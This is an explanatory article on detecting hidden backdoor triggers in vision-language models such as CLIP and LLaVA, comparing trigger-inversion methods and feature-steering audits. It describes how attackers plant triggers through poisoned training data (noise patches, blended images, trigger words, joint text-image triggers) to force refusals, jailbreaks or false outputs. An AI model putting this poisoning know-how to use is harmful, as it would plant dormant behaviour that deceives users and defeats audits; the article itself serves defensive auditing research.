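# Finding hidden triggers in multimodal models by steering features and asking for descriptions

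## Hidden triggers in multimodal models and what an audit must deliver

A backdoor, or trojan, is a behaviour that someone has planted in a machine-learning model and that stays dormant until a particular pattern, the trigger, appears in the input. Models that take both pictures and text can carry backdoors too. In an example from *BackdoorVLM* (2025), a benchmark of such attacks, a model is asked what has stopped at the intersection in a street photograph. It replies that a car is waiting at the crosswalk, but when the trigger is in the input, it replies that "the banana is stopped at a traffic light". A trigger for this swap can be as small as a 30-by-30-pixel square of random noise placed anywhere on the picture. When 5% of the training data contained the square, it caused the swap in 71.7% of the benchmark's test cases.

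The banana is the target behaviour, meaning whatever the attacker wants the model to output. The attack success rate is the share of triggered inputs that produce it. A useful backdoor has a high attack success rate but leaves performance on ordinary inputs unchanged, so ordinary testing misses it. *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (2026) describes a language model that agrees with whatever wrong answer the user has suggested when the question starts with "Quartz ledger:". Without the phrase, the model answers about 88% of questions correctly, much as an unpoisoned model would, so a tester could find the phrase only by guessing it.

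Trigger inversion avoids guessing the trigger by using optimisation to search for an input change that forces the target behaviour. A newer idea is to switch on the model's internal features one at a time and have the model describe the result, hoping that a planted trigger appears among the descriptions. Nobody has published a test of this procedure on a poisoned multimodal model. Its chance of working depends a good deal on which part of the model the attacker changed.

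### Two kinds of model, and where the poison sits

Contrastive models, of which CLIP is the best known, match pictures to captions. CLIP has an image encoder and a text encoder, and each turns its input into a vector in the same space. Training takes a batch of $N$ picture-caption pairs and pulls each picture's vector towards its own caption and away from the others. For picture $j$, with picture vector $z^x_j$ and caption vectors $z^t_k$, the loss that Huang, Erfani and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting Backdoor Samples in Contrastive Language Image Pretraining*, set out contains the term

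$$-\log\frac{\exp(\mathrm{sim}(z^x_j,z^t_j)/\tau)}{\sum_{k=1}^{N}\exp(\mathrm{sim}(z^x_j,z^t_k)/\tau)}$$

where sim measures similarity and $\tau$ is a scaling number that the model learns. A matching term does the same for each caption. CLIP writes no text of its own. To classify a picture, a user writes one caption per class ("a photo of a banana") and takes the caption whose vector lies closest, so a backdoor in CLIP works by moving triggered pictures next to the wrong caption. Very little poison will do it. Huang and colleagues put a 16-by-16-pixel patch on 0.01% of the training pairs, roughly 230 out of 2.3 million, and the patched pictures landed on "banana" every time. Ordinary image classifiers generally need 1% to 10%.

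Generative vision-language models produce free text. A vision encoder $E$ turns the image $I$ into features $v = E(I)$, and a small projection layer $P$ converts these into vectors $z = P(v)$ like those the language model uses for words. The language model takes $z$ and the user's text as input and generates its answer one token at a time. LLaVA and Qwen-VL, which recur in this literature, both have this architecture.

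Developers who tune such a model to follow instructions commonly train the projection layer and the language model and leave the vision encoder frozen. The poisoning in *BackdoorVLM* does the same by default. A frozen encoder produces the same numbers for a given picture before and after the attack, because the attack changes only the projection layer and the language model. The encoder must represent the noise patch, or the language model could not react to it, but it represents the patch as it would any small square of noise. An auditor who searches the encoder for features that the clean version lacks will therefore find none.

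The encoder can hold the backdoor, though. The benchmark tested LLaVA-1.5 with the noise patch planted at a 5% poisoning rate and varied which part was trained. Training only the encoder gave a 99.8% success rate for a forced refusal and 85.6% for making the model describe every picture as the Mona Lisa. Training only the language model gave 99.6% and 45.7%. The car-to-banana swap succeeded more often through the language model (64.0%) than through the encoder (41.4%). An auditor therefore has to establish which part holds the backdoor. The location also matters because a compromised encoder passes its backdoor on to the models that other developers build on it, as the survey *Adversarial Attacks on Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026) describes.

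### What a trigger can look like

Patches are the simplest form of trigger. A trigger can also be a second picture blended faintly over the whole image, such as the Hello Kitty drawing the benchmark uses at 20% strength, or a sinusoidal ripple too weak for most people to notice. Style triggers change the look of the whole scene. TrojAI, a US intelligence research programme on trojan detection, used filters such as a sepia tone. The *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* by Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues (2026) notes that these filters disrupt search methods designed for triggers that occupy one compact region. Attackers have also used physical objects in the scene, which require no image editing.

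A trigger can be set to work only under certain conditions. In some TrojAI models, a patch worked only on one class of object, only in one part of the picture, or only when it was red. To make sure the patch did nothing otherwise, the trainers included patches with no effect in the training data.

In text, the trigger may be an odd word ("BadMagic" in the benchmark) or a natural-looking sentence ("I watched this 3D movie."). Some triggers need both text and an image. In *Backdoor Attack on Vision Language Models with Stealthy Semantic Manipulation*, Zhong, Sun and colleagues (2025) used a mismatch in which the question mentions something red while the curtain in the picture is white. The word "red" and the curtain are each harmless alone. A backdoor planted through one channel can also be triggered through another. In *Under the Skin*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026) built images that set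 off a backdoor an attacker had planted through text.

Some of these forms are easier to put into words than others. A birthday cake or a sepia tone is easy to name, but it is much less clear what a model or a person would call a weak sinusoidal ripple. A mismatch between the question and the picture is not a visual feature at all.

### How well the attacks work

*BackdoorVLM* covers 12 attack methods on two open models, LLaVA-1.5-7B and Qwen2.5-VL-7B, and sorts target behaviours into five groups:

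- targeted refusal, where the model gives a fixed apology in place of an answer;
- malicious injection, where it answers normally and then adds the attacker's sentence;
- jailbreak, where it complies with harmful requests that it should refuse;
- concept substitution, which is the car and the banana;
- perceptual hijack, where it responds as though the picture were the Mona Lisa.

The clean training set has 20,000 examples. Adding 200 poisoned ones gives a poisoning rate of about 1%, and adding 1,000 gives about 5%. The attack success rates below, in per cent, are for LLaVA-1.5 with its encoder frozen.

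| Target behaviour | Trigger word, 1% poisoned | Blended picture, 1% | Noise patch, 1% | Noise patch, 5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Targeted refusal | 100.0 | 97.3 | 0.0 | 99.0 |
| Malicious injection | 100.0 | 93.5 | 0.0 | 98.3 |
| Jailbreak | 99.7 | 95.4 | 32.3 | 99.7 |
| Concept substitution | 73.0 | 70.2 | 17.1 | 71.7 |
| Perceptual hijack | 98.4 | 93.8 | 0.6 | 65.4 |

At 1% the small patch mostly fails. With it, the model complies with 32.3% of harmful requests in the jailbreak test, but the unpoisoned model already complies with 35.6% of the same requests. At 5% the patch works. Any test of an audit method therefore has to report the attack success rate of the backdoors it used, since a method shouldn't be faulted for missing a backdoor that doesn't work. Image triggers are less effective on Qwen2.5-VL. At 1% the blended image succeeds only 29.9% to 72.2% of the time there, while the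 trigger word still succeeds about 99% of the time or more on every target except concept substitution. The backdoors have little effect on ordinary use, with LLaVA's score on a standard set of visual questions falling from 76.7 to about 75.

A model trained on a joint trigger can learn one half and ignore the other. In the benchmark, a LLaVA model trained to refuse when a trigger word and a noise patch appeared together refused 100% of the time on the word alone and never on the patch alone. Adding training examples that paired only one half of the trigger with the normal answer corrected this for some attacks. One of these attacks then succeeded 98.8% of the time with both halves present, 9.3% with the text alone and 0.0% with the image alone. An auditor who varied only the visual input would see no effect in either kind of model.

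### Three jobs, three sets of scores

"Detecting a backdoor" can mean deciding whether a model is poisoned, recovering the trigger, or flagging the inputs that contain it. Papers on all three tasks report percentages in the high nineties, but those percentages measure different things.

Deciding whether a model is poisoned is a yes-or-no verdict on a whole model. The evaluator needs a collection of models, some clean and some poisoned, and computes

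$$\mathrm{TPR}=\frac{\text{poisoned models flagged}}{\text{all poisoned models}},\qquad \mathrm{FPR}=\frac{\text{clean models flagged}}{\text{all clean models}}.$$

The true positive rate, or recall, is the share of poisoned models that a detector flags, and the false positive rate is the share of clean models that it flags. Most detectors give a suspicion score, so both rates depend on the threshold. Plotting one rate against the other for every threshold gives a curve, and the area under it (AUROC, or AUC) is the probability that a randomly chosen poisoned model scores higher than a randomly chosen clean one. Random guessing gives 0.5. TrojAI began with a metric that penalized confident mistakes and switched to AUROC after its teams spent much of their time recalibrating probabilities. For CLIP models that users had adapted by tuning their prompts, *CLIP-Inspector* (2026) reports an AUROC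 of 0.973, against 0.495 and 0.687 for two older methods.

The clearest result on detecting poisoned generative vision-language models comes from *EntropyScan* (Ge, Wang and colleagues, 2026). Its detector runs clean pictures through a suspect model and an unpoisoned model of the same design, then compares how the first layer of each language model spreads its attention over the picture. On 96 poisoned and 96 clean models, it caught an average of 97.3% of the poisoned ones and flagged none of the clean ones, which had gone through the same fine-tuning on unpoisoned data. Weak backdoors are harder to detect. At the lowest poisoning rate of one attack, where the trigger worked only 16.2% of the time, the average score fell below the detector's threshold. The detector also gives no information about what the trigger is.

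Ge and colleagues also report an average AUC of 0.966, but it isn't directly comparable to CLIP-Inspector's 0.973. Their detector computes an AUC by comparing the suspect model's scores with the reference model's, picture by picture, and flags the suspect if the result reaches 0.8. CLIP-Inspector's AUC is based on ranking models against each other. Precision, the share of flagged models that are poisoned, depends on the mix of poisoned and clean models in the test. *Assimilation Matters* (2025), which looks for text triggers in CLIP-type models, reports 87.3% precision in one setting, so about one flagged model in eight was clean.

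Recovering the trigger asks for more. The natural score is the attack success rate of the auditor's reconstruction. *Why Are LLM Backdoor Defenses Fragmented?* (2026), on language models, writes the rate as

$$\mathrm{ASR}=\frac{1}{|\mathcal{T}|}\sum_{x\in\mathcal{T}}\mathbf{1}\big[F'(\tau(x))=y^{\mathrm{atk}}(x)\big]$$

where $F'$ is the poisoned model, $\tau(x)$ is the input $x$ with the trigger inserted, $y^{\mathrm{atk}}(x)$ is the output the attacker wants and $\mathcal{T}$ is the set of test inputs. To grade an auditor, put the recovered trigger in place of $\tau$.

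A high rate still doesn't prove that the auditor has found the trigger the attacker planted. Neural networks have many weak spots, and a thorough search can find an input change that forces the output but has nothing to do with the backdoor. *Trojan Detection in Large Language Models* (Maloyan, Verma and colleagues, 2024) describes a 2023 contest in which entrants found it much easier to produce strings that forced the output than to recover the planted ones. Such contests therefore also report recall over triggers, the share of the planted triggers that the method identified.

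A model can have a trigger that nobody planted. Huang and colleagues noticed 798 similar pictures of a birthday cake, all with the same caption, in CC3M, a public dataset of captioned images. They ran trigger inversion on a public CLIP model from the OpenCLIP project and recovered a cake pattern that worked 98.92% of the time when stuck on unrelated test pictures. This finding is a false positive if the audit is looking for evidence of an attacker, but correct if it is looking for evidence that a picture can hijack the model. Reese and colleagues report that false positives were a major problem throughout TrojAI, and that many were ordinary errors of badly trained networks.

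Flagging triggered inputs means judging single examples, either while the model is running or in the training data. The false positive rate is then the share of clean inputs that get flagged, and because triggered inputs are rare, even a low rate can mean that most flagged inputs are clean. The best detectors that Huang and colleagues tested separated patched training pairs from clean ones with an AUC of 99.86%, and removing the most suspicious 1% of the data was enough to stop the patch from working as a trigger. But when only 0.01% of the pairs were poisoned, at least 99 of every 100 pairs removed were clean. That loss is acceptable for a dataset with millions of pictures to spare, but so many false positives would be unmanageable for an auditor who must inspect every flagged item by hand, as one would with features and their descriptions.

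Auditors use steering-based descriptions to try to recover the trigger. A steering-based description is the text a model produces about a blank image while the auditor holds one visual feature on. The method can be scored on detecting whether a model has a trigger only if the auditor adds a rule for when a description is suspicious enough to flag the model, and also tests that rule on clean models.

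### Features and sparse autoencoders

The features in question come from a sparse autoencoder. At any layer, a model represents its input as a vector of activations $x$. Single entries of $x$ rarely stand for one thing, so researchers train a second, small network to rewrite $x$ as a sum of a few directions from a large dictionary:

$$f=\mathrm{ReLU}(W_{\mathrm{enc}}\,x+b_{\mathrm{enc}}),\qquad \hat{x}=W_{\mathrm{dec}}\,f+b_{\mathrm{dec}}.$$

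The left-hand equation is the encoder. It gives a strength $f_i$ for each feature, and ReLU sets negative values to zero. The right-hand equation is the decoder. It rebuilds the activation by adding up the columns of $W_{\mathrm{dec}}$, which are the features' directions, each weighted by its feature's strength. Training typically minimises $\lVert x-\hat{x}\rVert^2+\lambda\sum_i f_i$, where the first term penalises errors in the rebuilt activation and the second, weighted by $\lambda$, keeps most strengths at zero.

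In a small example, each activation has two numbers and the dictionary has three features, with directions $(1,0)$, $(0,1)$ and $(0.6,0.8)$. The rows of $W_{\mathrm{enc}}$ are $(1,-1)$, $(-2,1)$ and $(1,1)$, $b_{\mathrm{enc}}=(0,0,-2)$, and $b_{\mathrm{dec}}$ is zero. For the activation $x=(3,4)$, the encoder computes $-1$, $-2$ and $5$, and ReLU leaves $f=(0,0,5)$. The decoder returns $5\times(0.6,0.8)=(3,4)$, so one feature accounts for the whole activation. For $x=(3,3)$, the strengths are $(0,0,4)$ and the decoder returns $(2.4,3.2)$, which is close but not exact. In a real model, the part of the activation that the decoder fails to reproduce could be a faint trigger.

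Steering does the decoder's step manually, by adding a chosen multiple of a feature's direction to an activation. If the activation is $(0,0)$, on which no feature is active, adding five times the direction $(0.6,0.8)$ gives the later layers $(3,4)$, just as if the matching pattern had been in the picture. Real activations have hundreds or thousands of entries and real dictionaries have many thousands of features, but the arithmetic is the same.

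If the vision encoder stays frozen during poisoning, a sparse autoencoder trained in the same way on its activations for the same pictures will learn the same dictionary from the poisoned model as from the clean one, so comparing the two dictionaries is pointless. Steering could still help, because the altered language model is downstream of the encoder and may react when the auditor switches on the patch's feature. However, it may well respond with the apology or the banana, which would reveal the target behaviour but not the trigger.

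### What the auditor has to work with

Sparse autoencoders and steering both require the model's weights, or at least the ability to read and alter activations while it runs, so a customer who can only send queries cannot use them. They suit the case TrojAI was designed for, in which an organisation obtains a finished model from a supplier or a public repository and wants to check it before use. Such an organisation usually has no access to the training data, so it cannot use the data-cleaning approach of Huang and colleagues.

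Clean pictures are easy to get. EntropyScan needs 200 of them, and training a sparse autoencoder takes far more. If none of the training pictures contains anything like the trigger, the autoencoder may have no feature for it.

A clean reference model is very useful to an auditor when one exists. If an attacker downloads a public model, poisons it by fine-tuning and uploads the result under a similar name, the auditor can still compare it with the original. Reese and colleagues found that a known starting point made detection significantly easier, since the auditor could probe the difference between the two sets of weights. TrojAI's teams had no such reference for models trained from scratch. With steering, the auditor could also switch on the same visual feature in the clean model and read a description that the backdoor has not overwritten.

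Knowing the target behaviour narrows the search more than anything else. CLIP-Inspector doesn't need this knowledge because a classifier has a fixed list of classes, and the method runs a short optimisation of about 32 steps for each one. A generative model has no such list, so the target could be any sentence the model can write. But an auditor who already has a complaint, for example that the model sometimes calls cars bananas, can look for whatever makes "banana" more likely.

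## Reconstructing triggers by optimisation

An auditor who has a model's weights can calculate gradients, which show how a small change to each pixel would alter the output. In trigger inversion, the auditor picks a label, starts from random noise, and uses the gradients to adjust the noise until adding it to any picture makes the model give that label. If a surprisingly small change is enough, someone may have planted a trigger.

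*Neural Cleanse* (Wang, Yao and colleagues, 2019) turned this into a test for image classifiers, and most later methods modify its procedure. One of its examples of a backdoor is a face-recognition model that identifies anyone as Bill Gates when a specific symbol is in the picture.

### Small masks and the outlier score

The search has two unknowns. The pattern $p$ is a picture-sized array of colours. The mask $m$ holds a number between 0 and 1 for every pixel, which sets how much of the pattern covers the original picture $x$:

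$$x'=(1-m)\odot x+m\odot p$$

The symbol $\odot$ means multiplying pixel by pixel. Where the mask is 0 the original shows through, and where it is 1 the pattern replaces it. For a candidate label $y$ and $n$ clean pictures, gradient descent minimises

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\ell\big(f(x'_i),y\big)+\lambda\lVert m\rVert_1 .$$

The first term is small when the classifier $f$ gives label $y$ to all the altered pictures. The second adds up the entries of the mask, so it is small when the pattern covers little of the picture. The program adjusts the weight $\lambda$ during the search, shrinking the mask while $f$ still classifies nearly all the pictures as $y$. It then repeats the search for every other label, giving the auditor one mask size per label.

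A pattern has to cover a good part of each picture to make a clean model identify every face as Bill Gates. In the poisoned model, the symbol alone is enough, so the mask for "Bill Gates" comes out much smaller than the masks for other names.

Neural Cleanse decides what counts as "much smaller" with the median absolute deviation (MAD). Suppose a classifier has seven labels and the search returns masks of these sizes, in pixels (the numbers are invented):

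| Label | A | B | C | D | E | F | G |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mask size | 52 | 58 | 61 | 64 | 67 | 73 | 15 |
| Distance from the median | 9 | 3 | 0 | 3 | 6 | 12 | 46 |

The median size is 61. The median of the distances in the bottom row is 6, and that is the MAD. The anomaly index of a label with mask size $s$ is

$$\frac{|s-\text{median}|}{1.4826\times\text{MAD}},$$

where the constant puts the MAD on the same scale as a standard deviation for bell-shaped data. Label G scores $46/8.9=5.2$ and label F scores 1.3. The usual cut-off is 2, and only unusually small masks count, so the auditor reports the model as poisoned with G as the likely target. An ordinary score based on the mean and standard deviation would give G only 2.3, because G itself drags the mean down and inflates the standard deviation.

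The same calculation produces false alarms. If G's mask had measured 40 pixels, its index would be 2.4 and the auditor would still flag the model. But a mask two-thirds the typical size may only mean that G is an easy class to imitate.

The method also assumes that the trigger is small. In *Rethinking the Reverse-engineering of Trojan Triggers*, Wang, Mei and colleagues (2022) observed that inversion methods built on this assumption fail to detect models whose trigger is a change of style.

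### Searching without a list of labels

Neural Cleanse needs a list of labels to loop over, and an image encoder has none until a later developer trains a classifier on top of it. Feng, Tao and colleagues (2023), in *Detecting Backdoors in Pre-trained Encoders*, showed how this defeats the test. They planted a backdoor in a small encoder so that any picture with the trigger received almost the same vector as a photograph of the house number "1". They then trained three classifiers on the encoder's output. Neural Cleanse gave an index of 2.18, just over the cut-off, for the classifier that recognises house numbers, but only 1.23 and 1.49 for those that recognise everyday objects and traffic signs, respectively. All three used the same poisoned encoder, but only the first had a label for the attacker's target.

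Their own method, DECREE, does without a target. A trigger in a poisoned encoder pulls all pictures to one place, so the altered pictures end up close to each other, wherever that place is. Feng and colleagues measured the average cosine similarity among 1,024 random pictures, which is 1 when all the vectors point the same way. Adding the trigger raised it from 0.24 to 0.99 in a poisoned encoder, and only from 0.22 to 0.29 in a clean one. DECREE therefore looks for the smallest mask that brings the pictures together:

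$$\min_{m,p}\lVert m\rVert_1\quad\text{subject to}\quad\frac{1}{N^2}\sum_{i,j}\cos\big(E(x'_i),E(x'_j)\big)>0.99$$

where $E$ is the encoder and $N$ is the number of pictures in a batch. If the mask's size is less than a tenth of the largest possible value, DECREE reports the encoder as poisoned. One search per encoder is enough and takes 15 to 20 seconds. It gives no target, although with CLIP an auditor could look up which captions lie nearest to the place where the pictures gather.

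Finding the target is the first step in the method of Sun, Li and colleagues (2025), in *InverTune*. CLIP can compare a picture with any caption at all, so the list of possible targets has no natural end. Sun and colleagues settle for the 1,000 class names of ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs, and they avoid a separate search for each. They compute a single universal adversarial perturbation, a pattern that makes CLIP misclassify as many pictures as possible without aiming at any particular wrong answer. They then count CLIP's answers with and without it and take the class that gained most:

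$$y_t=\arg\max_{y}\big(P_{\mathrm{adv}}(y)-P_{\mathrm{clean}}(y)\big)$$

The backdoor has made one wrong answer easier to reach than the rest, so the perturbation tends to push pictures towards that answer. Sun and colleagues planted "mushroom" as the target with six attacks. In all six, the share of pictures classified as mushroom rose more than the share for any other class, but the margin varied widely. Under BadCLIP, which optimises its patch for CLIP, mushroom rose by 97.2 percentage points and the runner-up, "agaric", by 2.1. Under WaNet, which warps the picture slightly, mushroom rose by 26.4 points and agaric by 26.0. An agaric is itself a mushroom, so choosing it by mistake would have done little harm. Under BadEncoder, mushroom rose by only 4.2 points and the runner-up, "pillow", by 0.6.

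With a target in hand, the second step searches for a mask and a pattern as Neural Cleanse does, but with a four-part loss:

$$L=5\,L_{\mathrm{align}}+0.5\,L_{\mathrm{emb}}+L_{\mathrm{sim}}+0.01\,L_{\mathrm{mask}}$$

- $L_{\mathrm{align}}$ is CLIP's own contrastive loss, with the target's caption as the correct match for every altered picture.
- $L_{\mathrm{emb}}$ is the distance between the altered picture's vector and the original's. It keeps the search from dragging the picture further across the embedding space than it needs to.
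- $L_{\mathrm{sim}}$ is one minus a standard score of how similar the two pictures look.
- $L_{\mathrm{mask}}$ is the mask's size, as in Neural Cleanse.

The weights are a guess about what attackers do, and the result depends on them. When Sun and colleagues raised the last weight from 0.01 to 0.1, the recovered trigger's success rate fell from 84% to 43% for a small noise patch, and from 76% to 0.05% for a sinusoidal ripple, which covers the whole picture. An auditor who doesn't know the trigger's form has no obvious way to choose the weights.

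### Triggers split between a picture and a question

A search that changes only one kind of input cannot find a joint trigger. *TIJO* (Sur, Sikka and colleagues, 2023) addresses this problem for visual question answering, where a model receives a picture and a question. The attacker's trigger is a patch in the picture plus a word in the question. Unlike LLaVA, these older models use an object detector, which picks out 36 regions of the picture and computes a vector for each. The question-answering model then combines these vectors with the question and chooses from a fixed list of answers.

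Optimising the patch pixel by pixel failed. The detector may not select a region that contains the patch, and even when Sur and colleagues forced it to, its output kept little useful information about a random patch, so the gradients vanished. They instead searched for a vector $v$ to add to all 36 region vectors that the detector outputs, together with a word $t$, choosing both to minimise the model's loss for a candidate answer.

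Words need a different kind of step, because a program can't nudge one word slightly towards another. Sur and colleagues represent the current word by its vector $e(t)$, compute the gradient of the loss $L$ there, and switch to the vocabulary word $w$ that minimises

$$\big[e(w)-e(t)\big]^{\top}\nabla_{e(t)}L .$$

This estimates how much replacing $t$ with $w$ would change the loss. Fifteen rounds of updating the vector and the word are enough. The search then repeats for every possible answer and keeps the lowest loss.

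That lowest loss is the model's suspicion score. To decide whether a score indicates poisoning, Sur and colleagues train a simple classifier on models they already know to be clean or poisoned. The auditor therefore needs such models, preferably of the same designs as the models being audited, because the range of losses varies by design.

### Triggers too faint for a mask

Prompt tuning, the setting of *CLIP-Inspector*, adapts CLIP to a new task with little computation. Both encoders stay frozen. A small added network takes the picture's vector and generates extra word vectors for the class captions, and a dishonest supplier can hide a backdoor in that network. The trigger barely changes the picture's vector, but it causes the small network to shift the caption vectors so that the target's caption is nearest to the picture. DECREE would not find this backdoor, because it inspects the encoder,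 which the attack leaves unchanged.

CLIP-Inspector drops the mask. It searches for a change $\delta$ to the whole picture, and limits every pixel to 4 steps out of 255, which is too faint to see. For each candidate class $c$ it maximises

$$\frac{1}{|D|}\sum_{x\in D}\Big[l_c(x+\delta)-\max_{c'\neq c}l_{c'}(x+\delta)\Big],$$

the average lead of class $c$ over its closest rival, where $l$ is the similarity between picture and caption. The set $D$ holds about 1,000 unlabelled pictures unrelated to the task. The score for a class rises with the recovered trigger's success rate and with the ease of the search, and a class more than two standard deviations above the model's average makes the model suspect.

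Without a strict limit on $\delta$, finding a trigger that works is little evidence that a model is poisoned. On one set of CLIP models, Neural Cleanse found a trigger for the planted target that worked more than 99% of the time, but it also found one for the same class in the clean model that worked 99.6% of the time. Under the limit of 4 steps, CLIP-Inspector's trigger for that class worked 7.5% of the time in the clean model and between 73% and 99% in the four poisoned ones.

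### How many poisoned models the methods catch

The table omits backdoor removal, which is a separate task. The last column shows how often the auditor's reconstructed trigger forces the target output.

| Method and kind of model | Poisoned models flagged | Clean models flagged | AUROC | Success of recovered trigger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feng and colleagues: DECREE, all image encoders | 330 of 333 | 2 of 111 | 0.998 | No target to measure against |
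| DECREE, CLIP encoders only | 69 of 72 | 0 of 24 | 1.000 | No target to measure against |
| Sur and colleagues: TIJO, question answering, joint triggers | 85.6% of all models classified correctly | Part of the same figure | 0.92 | 26% to 98% as vectors, 0% to 27% as image patches |
| *CLIP-Inspector*, prompt-tuned CLIP | 38 of 40 | 1 of 10 | 0.973 | 95% on average for BadCLIP |
| Sun and colleagues: InverTune, CLIP | Correct target in 6 of 6 | Not tested | None | 76% to 91% |

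DECREE has the best figures, but on the easiest test. Most of the encoders were small networks for 32-by-32-pixel pictures, and the standard trigger was a white square. For attacks that aimed at a target picture, Feng and colleagues kept only encoders whose backdoor worked at least 99% of the time. The three encoders that DECREE missed were all CLIP encoders with a text target, for which the attacker had used many different captions and the triggered pictures clustered less tightly. DECREE also missed the CTRL attack, whose faint trigger spreads over the whole picture.

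CLIP-Inspector flagged 95% of the 40 poisoned models and named the right target class in 37 of them. It also flagged one of the ten clean models, but with so few clean models, the true false positive rate could be anywhere from under 1% to about 45%. *CLIP-Inspector* states in its conclusion that the method detected 94% of poisoned models, but 94% is the share of all 50 models it classified correctly.

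Its three errors all came from tasks on which the model performed poorly, such as telling aircraft types or textures apart. One of these tasks, classifying land use in satellite images, has only ten classes. Among ten values, none can lie more than three standard deviations above the mean, so a backdoor can exceed a cut-off of two by only a small margin.

Neural Cleanse did much worse on the same 50 models. It identified 4 of the 40 targets and wrongly flagged 140 other classes, and its AUROC was no better than guessing. Three of the four attacks used triggers that a small mask can't imitate. The comparison shows that the older method doesn't suit these attacks, but it is little evidence of how the method performs on the visible patches it was designed to find.

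On the larger tasks, CLIP-Inspector searched a sample of 50 candidate classes that always included the true target, which a real auditor may not be able to ensure. If the target were missing, nothing would direct the search towards the backdoor, and it could miss it, as Neural Cleanse missed the house number among the traffic signs.

TIJO detected joint triggers best when it searched the question and the picture together, with an AUC of 0.92. Searching the picture alone gave 0.67 and searching the question alone gave 0.46. The picture-only figure is above chance because some designs had partly learned to respond to the patch by itself. Joint triggers with a plain coloured patch were easier to detect (AUC 0.97) than those whose patch the attacker had optimised (0.86).

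A false positive rate isn't defined for InverTune, because its first step always selects the class that gained most, even in a clean model. To use it as a detector, an auditor would need a threshold for how large a gain is suspicious. That threshold would probably have to be low, since the gain for BadEncoder was 4.2 points.

### What the reconstruction tells the auditor

An auditor whose search succeeds learns which output the attacker wanted, but much less about the trigger unless it is a word. Sur and colleagues recovered the planted word 95% of the time in question-answering models with only a text trigger, and 75.6% of the time for joint triggers. Many of the misses were close, such as "disease" for "diseases" and "horrifying" for "terrifying". Others were useless, such as "nasa" for "stool".

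Image triggers are harder to reconstruct accurately. InverTune's reconstructions appear in the bottom right-hand corner when the attacker put a patch there, and across the whole picture when the trigger covered it. This could tell an auditor where to look and roughly what type of trigger to expect. DECREE's reconstructions also tend towards the trigger's corner, but they don't resemble the white square used as the trigger. Researchers have tested whether human judges can recognise triggers in such images, using reconstructions from TABOR, a refinement of Neural Cleanse.

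In at least one case, the trigger that CLIP-Inspector reconstructs can't be the attacker's pattern. One of its test attacks blends a visible image into the picture and changes pixels by 40 steps or more. The reconstruction could change pixels by at most 4 steps but still forced the target output 99% of the time on a set of everyday objects. The search had found a different pattern that produces the same output, and a person would see nothing in it.

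TIJO's results show most clearly the gap between finding a vector inside the model that sets off a backdoor and finding an image that does. When the trigger was purely visual, the recovered vector set off the backdoor 91% to 100% of the time, depending on the model's design. Sur and colleagues then tried to turn each vector into a patch that could be pasted onto a photograph, but those patches worked only 0% to 6% of the time. This leaves the auditor without a picture of the trigger, which is a good reason to want a method that describes such vectors in words.

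### Triggers that nobody planted

In some of the clean models that Sur and colleagues tested, the search reached a loss close to zero, as low as in poisoned models. They call the resulting triggers natural trojans, and three of the ten designs were especially prone to them. The birthday cake in Section 1, which hijacks a public CLIP model, is an example of the same phenomenon in a contrastive model.

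Natural triggers limit every inversion method because the optimisation measures only whether an input change forces the output, not how the model came to respond to that change. A model trained on ordinary data may have learned that a texture nearly always goes with a particular answer, and the search will find that texture just as it would find a planted patch. Detection therefore works only if planted triggers are reliably smaller, fainter or easier to find than natural ones.

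A more powerful search makes this harder. If $A$ is the set of changes that one method can try and $B$ is a larger set that contains $A$, then

$$\min_{\delta\in B}L(\delta)\le\min_{\delta\in A}L(\delta).$$

Allowing more kinds of change can only lower the best loss, and it does so for clean models as well. In TIJO's tests on models with a purely visual trigger, Sur and colleagues found that when they searched the picture alone, the recovered trigger's success rate separated clean from poisoned models with an AUC of about 0.9. When they let the search alter the question as well, the AUC fell to about 0.55, little better than guessing, because the search could then switch the answers of clean models too. The lowest loss remained informative, so TIJO relies on it.

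A restricted search can instead miss real backdoors. CLIP-Inspector's limit of 4 steps excludes most natural triggers, but a real object in the scene is far outside that limit. If a backdoor responds to such an object, the method can find it only if some faint pattern also happens to activate it. *CLIP-Inspector* does not test the method on triggers of that kind. Attackers who know how the search works can also train a model to ignore near-copies of the trigger, though this usually makes the attack somewhat less effective.

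An auditor who has a clean reference model can try the recovered trigger on both that model and the fine-tuned one. If the trigger works equally well on both, the fine-tuning didn't create it. Without a reference model, the auditor has found a weakness but has no good evidence of sabotage.

### Using the reconstruction for repair

Both CLIP methods also remove the backdoor, which is InverTune's main purpose. InverTune finds the neurons that react most to the recovered trigger and retrains only those, so that they respond the same way to triggered and clean pictures. Across the six attacks, the original trigger's average success rate on ImageNet fell from 90.2% to 0.3%, a drop of 89.9 percentage points. Sun and colleagues give 97.87 as the average reduction in their abstract, but their results table shows that this is the drop for BadCLIP alone. Average accuracy on clean pictures fell from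 57.6% to 55.0%.

CLIP-Inspector repairs a model by adding the recovered trigger to correctly labelled pictures and retraining the small network on them. This cut the attacks' average success rate from 84.4% to 6.1%. In the controls, retraining with random noise instead of the trigger cut it only to 52.7%, and retraining with a trigger recovered for the wrong class cut it only to 47.0%. The recovered trigger therefore shares something specific with the planted one, even when the two look nothing alike.

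However, repair results don't measure how well a defence detects backdoors. Every model in these experiments was poisoned, so false alarms were impossible. The experiments also show that a defender can remove a backdoor without learning what the trigger was.

### Models that write free text

Results for these inversion methods come from encoders, from CLIP with a list of captions, and from question-answering models with a list of answers. None of them shows how well inversion would work on LLaVA or Qwen-VL. For one known target sentence the change is simple in principle. If the sentence consists of tokens $y_1,\dots,y_K$ and the user's question is $q$, the auditor can search for an altered picture $x'$ that minimises

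$$-\sum_{k=1}^{K}\log P\big(y_k\mid y_1,\dots,y_{k-1},x',q\big),$$

which makes the whole sentence likely. A fixed apology fits this formula. Calling cars bananas doesn't, because the correct wording of the false answer differs from picture to picture, and neither does complying with harmful requests. An auditor with no complaint to start from would also have to guess the sentence.

DECREE does not need a target, and an auditor could run it on the vision encoder of a generative model. But the backdoor would not be in the encoder if the attacker had left the encoder frozen and trained the language model, as is common. TIJO comes closest to what the task requires because it handles pictures and questions together, but it depends on the fixed answers.

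*BackdoorIDS* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026), which has been tested on LLaVA-1.5, flags suspicious pictures as they arrive, without reconstructing the trigger. It divides a picture into 256 squares and covers them one by one in random order, passing each version through the vision encoder. An ordinary picture's vector changes gradually as detail disappears, while a triggered picture's vector hardly changes until enough of the trigger is covered, then jumps, because the intact trigger dominates the encoder's attention. If the vectors form more than one cluster, the method flags the picture.

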